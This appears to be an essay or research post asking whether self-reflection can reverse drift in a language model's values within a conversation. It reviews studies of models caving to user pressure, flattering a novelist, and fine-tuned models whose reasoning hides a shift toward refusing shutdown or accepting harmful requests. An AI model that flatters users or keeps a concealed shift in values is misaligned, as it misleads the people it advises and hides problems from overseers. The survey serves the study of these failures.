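This is positive only if $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. Drift lowers $a$, so a drifted assistant has more to gain from reflection than a fresh one. Suppose the novelist's assistant warns against the printing in 20% of replies, compared with 90% in a clean context, and changes its answers at the same rates as Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies. One request to reconsider would raise the rate of warnings from 20% to 52%. The same request in a fresh chat would lower it from 90% to 82%. If these rates held for every further request, both would approach 76%, where gains and losses balance. Repeated reflection would then move the model towards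 a level set by $c$ and $k$, which need not be the clean-context baseline.

The real rates could be quite different. Lee's models gave wrong answers in a clean context, presumably because they lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, whereas the novelist's assistant has the knowledge it needs. Its errors might therefore be easier to correct, unless the thirty turns keep causing it to repeat them.

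### Sound reasoning, wrong answer

A model can reflect soundly and still give a wrong answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, put Qwen3-32B through eight rounds of pressure after each question, using doubt, emotional appeals, claims of expertise and wrong suggestions. In one case, the model had correctly said where tonsil tissue is found. After a single "Are you sure?", its reasoning went through the options again and concluded that the answer was C, but its reply to the user gave D.

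On general-knowledge questions, the reasoning still reached the right conclusion in 34 of the 67 cases where the model first gave a wrong answer under pressure. With reasoning switched off, the right answer appeared somewhere in the model's text in only 12.8% of such cases. But the model also gave in more often without reasoning, in 30.1% of cases compared with 12.0%, so reasoning prevented more failures than remained when it was on.

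Making the model's answers match its reasoning did more harm than good. The researchers had a program rewrite every answer that disagreed with the conclusion of the reasoning. This corrected 13% of the rewritten answers and turned 56% from right to wrong. A mismatch does not show whether the answer or the reasoning is right. Reasoning written under pressure also mentions the option the user has been pushing, and the researchers think the program often used that option as the new answer.

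Something similar happens with values, even without pressure. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, gave models everyday dilemmas and asked which of ten values, such as benevolence or security, good advice should encourage. The models then wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of explicit reasoning, and an AI judge identified the values in it. The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values in 500 dilemmas, where 1 is a perfect match and random labels would score about 0.3.

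| Model | Advice at once | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three of the four models and improved it in the newest, Gemini 3 Flash. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) also found some benefit in recent models. DeepSeek-V3.1's moral verdict varied with the demographic group of the people involved in three of ten scenarios with thinking off, and in one of ten with it on. Ten scenarios are too few to establish much.

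Rakshit and colleagues had more success when a separate program audited and rewrote the finished advice than when it repaired the reasoning. The opposite happened with Qwen3-32B, possibly because their program compared the advice with a fixed profile of target values, a standard from outside the conversation. The novelist could similarly ask the assistant to check each piece of advice against a written rule, such as "state the most likely financial result". This requires less judgement from the assistant than deciding whether it has been honest.

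### Reasoning that covers a shift

The most encouraging evidence comes from models that had drifted through training. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varied the share that was subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would turn down resources it didn't need, accept being shut down and refuse harmful requests. These questions are much closer to testing values than trivia questions are. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse after training on three-quarters harmful advice than after training on only correct advice, and the shift showed only when the harmful share reached 90%.

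But the shift was still present in the activations, where it grew steadily with the harmful share. The answers showed the same pattern when Kaplan switched the reasoning off. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift. Meaningless text in place of the reasoning seemed to hide roughly half as much, though this estimate is less certain. Part of the benefit may therefore have nothing to do with reflection. Similarly, businesslike exchanges about kilometres partly restored the usual manner in coding sessions.

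If reasoning can override a change in the weights, it might also override one caused by context, although the flattering turns would still be in the context while the model reasoned. The benefit would last only as long as the reasoning, so the assistant might give the novelist frank advice when it thinks at length about the $20,000 but return to flattery when it answers a passing remark.

### Models that interrupt themselves

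Models sometimes correct themselves without being asked. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain everyday and technical subjects while they pushed its activations towards an unrelated topic. In one reply, the model began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. It restarted like this in 7.4% of replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved their answers in less than 1%.

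Instructing the model to stop and get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of replies with a restart to 31.7% and the share with a successful restart to 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction, so the instruction made the model try to correct itself more often but did not make it better at doing so.

A control experiment shows that off-topic text in the model's own reply can trigger a correction without the model detecting the interference in its activations. The researchers took the off-topic openings of steered replies, placed them at the start of new replies by the same model without steering, and let it continue. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered test. About 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering.

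The assistant can read its own flattery in the same way. However, even the unsteered model openly restarted in fewer than one case in seven, and excessive praise is much harder to spot than an explanation of probability that turns into a list of body positions. The novelist's old messages, which caused the drift, also stay in the context.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small coding models often wrote nearly the same program again when they could see their failed attempt. Reflecting on the failure first reduced these near-copies by about a third. But the smallest model solved 6.1 percentage points more problems when it tried again without seeing the failed attempt than when it reflected. The largest model did equally well both ways, though it needed 2.5 times as much output when it reflected. Where a fresh attempt is possible, reflection may therefore require more output without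 improving the result.

### Sounding recovered

A reflection could also restore the tone without reversing the drift. Similarly, the agents that chatted normally again after the user objected seldom answered as Paul. Fraile Navarro also ran ten sessions that omitted Paul's description from the system prompt and his name from the user's greeting. None of these agents showed any visible problem, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked directly.

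Here a question about the model itself revealed a shift that ordinary conversation had hidden. This suggests that self-descriptions can be informative, at least about changes caused by context. But the question was neutral and its answer could be checked, unlike "You're not flattering me any more, are you?", which is leading and hard to check. The question also only detected the shift, and repairing it still required the missing description. These results concern identity, and a model could lose a persona without changing how it weighs honesty against kindness.

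### Measuring before and after

No published study seems to have measured a model's values in a drifted conversation, asked the model to reflect, and then measured them again. Lampinen and colleagues measured representations of facts, Rakshit and colleagues measured values without any drift, and Kaplan measured something close to values in models that had drifted through training.

One older study measured a model before a shift, after it, and after an attempt to reverse it, but tested neither reflection nor values. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 a human anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. The model scored 30.8 at the start, 67.8 on average after stories of traumatic events, and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the story. The exercise removed about 63% of the rise, and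 neutral text reduced the score less. The scores describe the model's questionnaire answers, not what it felt. The researchers also supplied the calming text, so the model did not have to lower its score unaided.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. A model would answer the same value questions in a clean context, after the drift, and after reflecting on the drifted conversation. In one control, the model would reflect in a clean context, to show the effect of the request alone. In another, it would write something unrelated after the drift, as long as the reflection. Some questions should cover matters the reflection never mentions, such as whether the novelist should leave her job.
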